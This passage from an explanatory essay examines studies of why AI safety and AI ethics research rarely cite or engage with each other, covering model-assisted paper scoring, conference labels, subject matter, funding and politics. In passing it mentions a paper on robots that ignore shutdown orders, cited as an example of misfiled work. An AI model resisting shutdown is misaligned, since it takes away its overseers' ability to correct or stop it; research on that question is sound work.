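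The scores are fairly rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read and scored 272 papers and compared their scores with the model's. Agreement was initially 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The final figures therefore partly reflect how persuasive the model was. The count of papers that never mention the other field should be more reliable, since it needs less judgement.

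Sorting papers by conference also creates errors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat AIES as an ethics conference, but Carey's paper on robots that ignore shutdown orders appeared there, as did the two alignment papers from the Berkeley group. Some of the "ethics" papers that discuss safety may therefore be safety papers. The period covered begins in 2018, so most of the papers date from after 2019, when more people in each field had heard of the other. The proportion of fairness papers that mentioned safety in 2018 and 2019 may have been lower than a quarter.

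### Publishing habits, aims and politics

The researchers Roytburg and Miller studied all published at refereed computing conferences, yet most of their collaborations stayed on one side, which suggests that separate outlets were not the main obstacle. The way the labels work explains part of this result, but probably not all of it. Publishing habits from the 2010s could still have had an influence, since people who met through FAT* or the Alignment Forum may have kept working together for years. By 2020, though, the researchers in the study could easily find each other's papers in the same databases and sometimes in the same proceedings.

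About 40 per cent of the safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined referred to ethics, but only about one in eight of those went beyond a brief mention. Safety researchers who mentioned ethics had at least heard of the field, and the 26 ethics papers that rejected the safety framing came from people who knew enough about it to disagree. In both cases, something other than difficulty in finding the other field's work limited the exchange.

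Subject matter partly explains why some papers engaged with both fields and others did not. Nearly a third of the "bridging" papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones, because a method for teaching an AI system people's values raises the question of whose values to teach. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with resistance to hostile inputs, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Much of the technical work in both fields gave researchers no reason to engage with the other field.

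Differences in aims and politics probably mattered too, but neither study measured them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that funding, lobbying and rivalry between countries may be the main causes of open conflict between the fields, but leave the question to others. The fairness researchers who answered Laufer's survey leaned strongly left, and no comparable survey of safety researchers from the same years is at hand. Many donors to safety research preferred problems that others neglected. Large companies and newspapers were already paying attention to bias by 2017, so those donors could support fairness research in principle and still see little reason to fund it.

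Fairness researchers may have mentioned safety research less often than the reverse because of where it was published. Much safety work appeared on forums and laboratory websites, and a fairness researcher who relied on the ACM Digital Library would not have come across it. Safety researchers could hardly have missed fairness research, because the press widely covered "Machine Bias" and "Gender Shades". The difference in outlets and the difference in publicity would each produce the same imbalance, and the available figures cannot separate their effects.

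Roytburg and Miller presented their study to an association founded to bring AI safety and AI ethics together, and noted that the call for papers for its conference put the two subjects in separate tracks. Both groups have published at AIES since 2018, so it offers a longer test of whether sharing a conference brings them together. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined AIES papers with those from FAccT, the fairness conference, so their results do not show whether AIES authors were more likely to mention safety than FAccT authors. Their labelled papers are public, so anyone could make that comparison.
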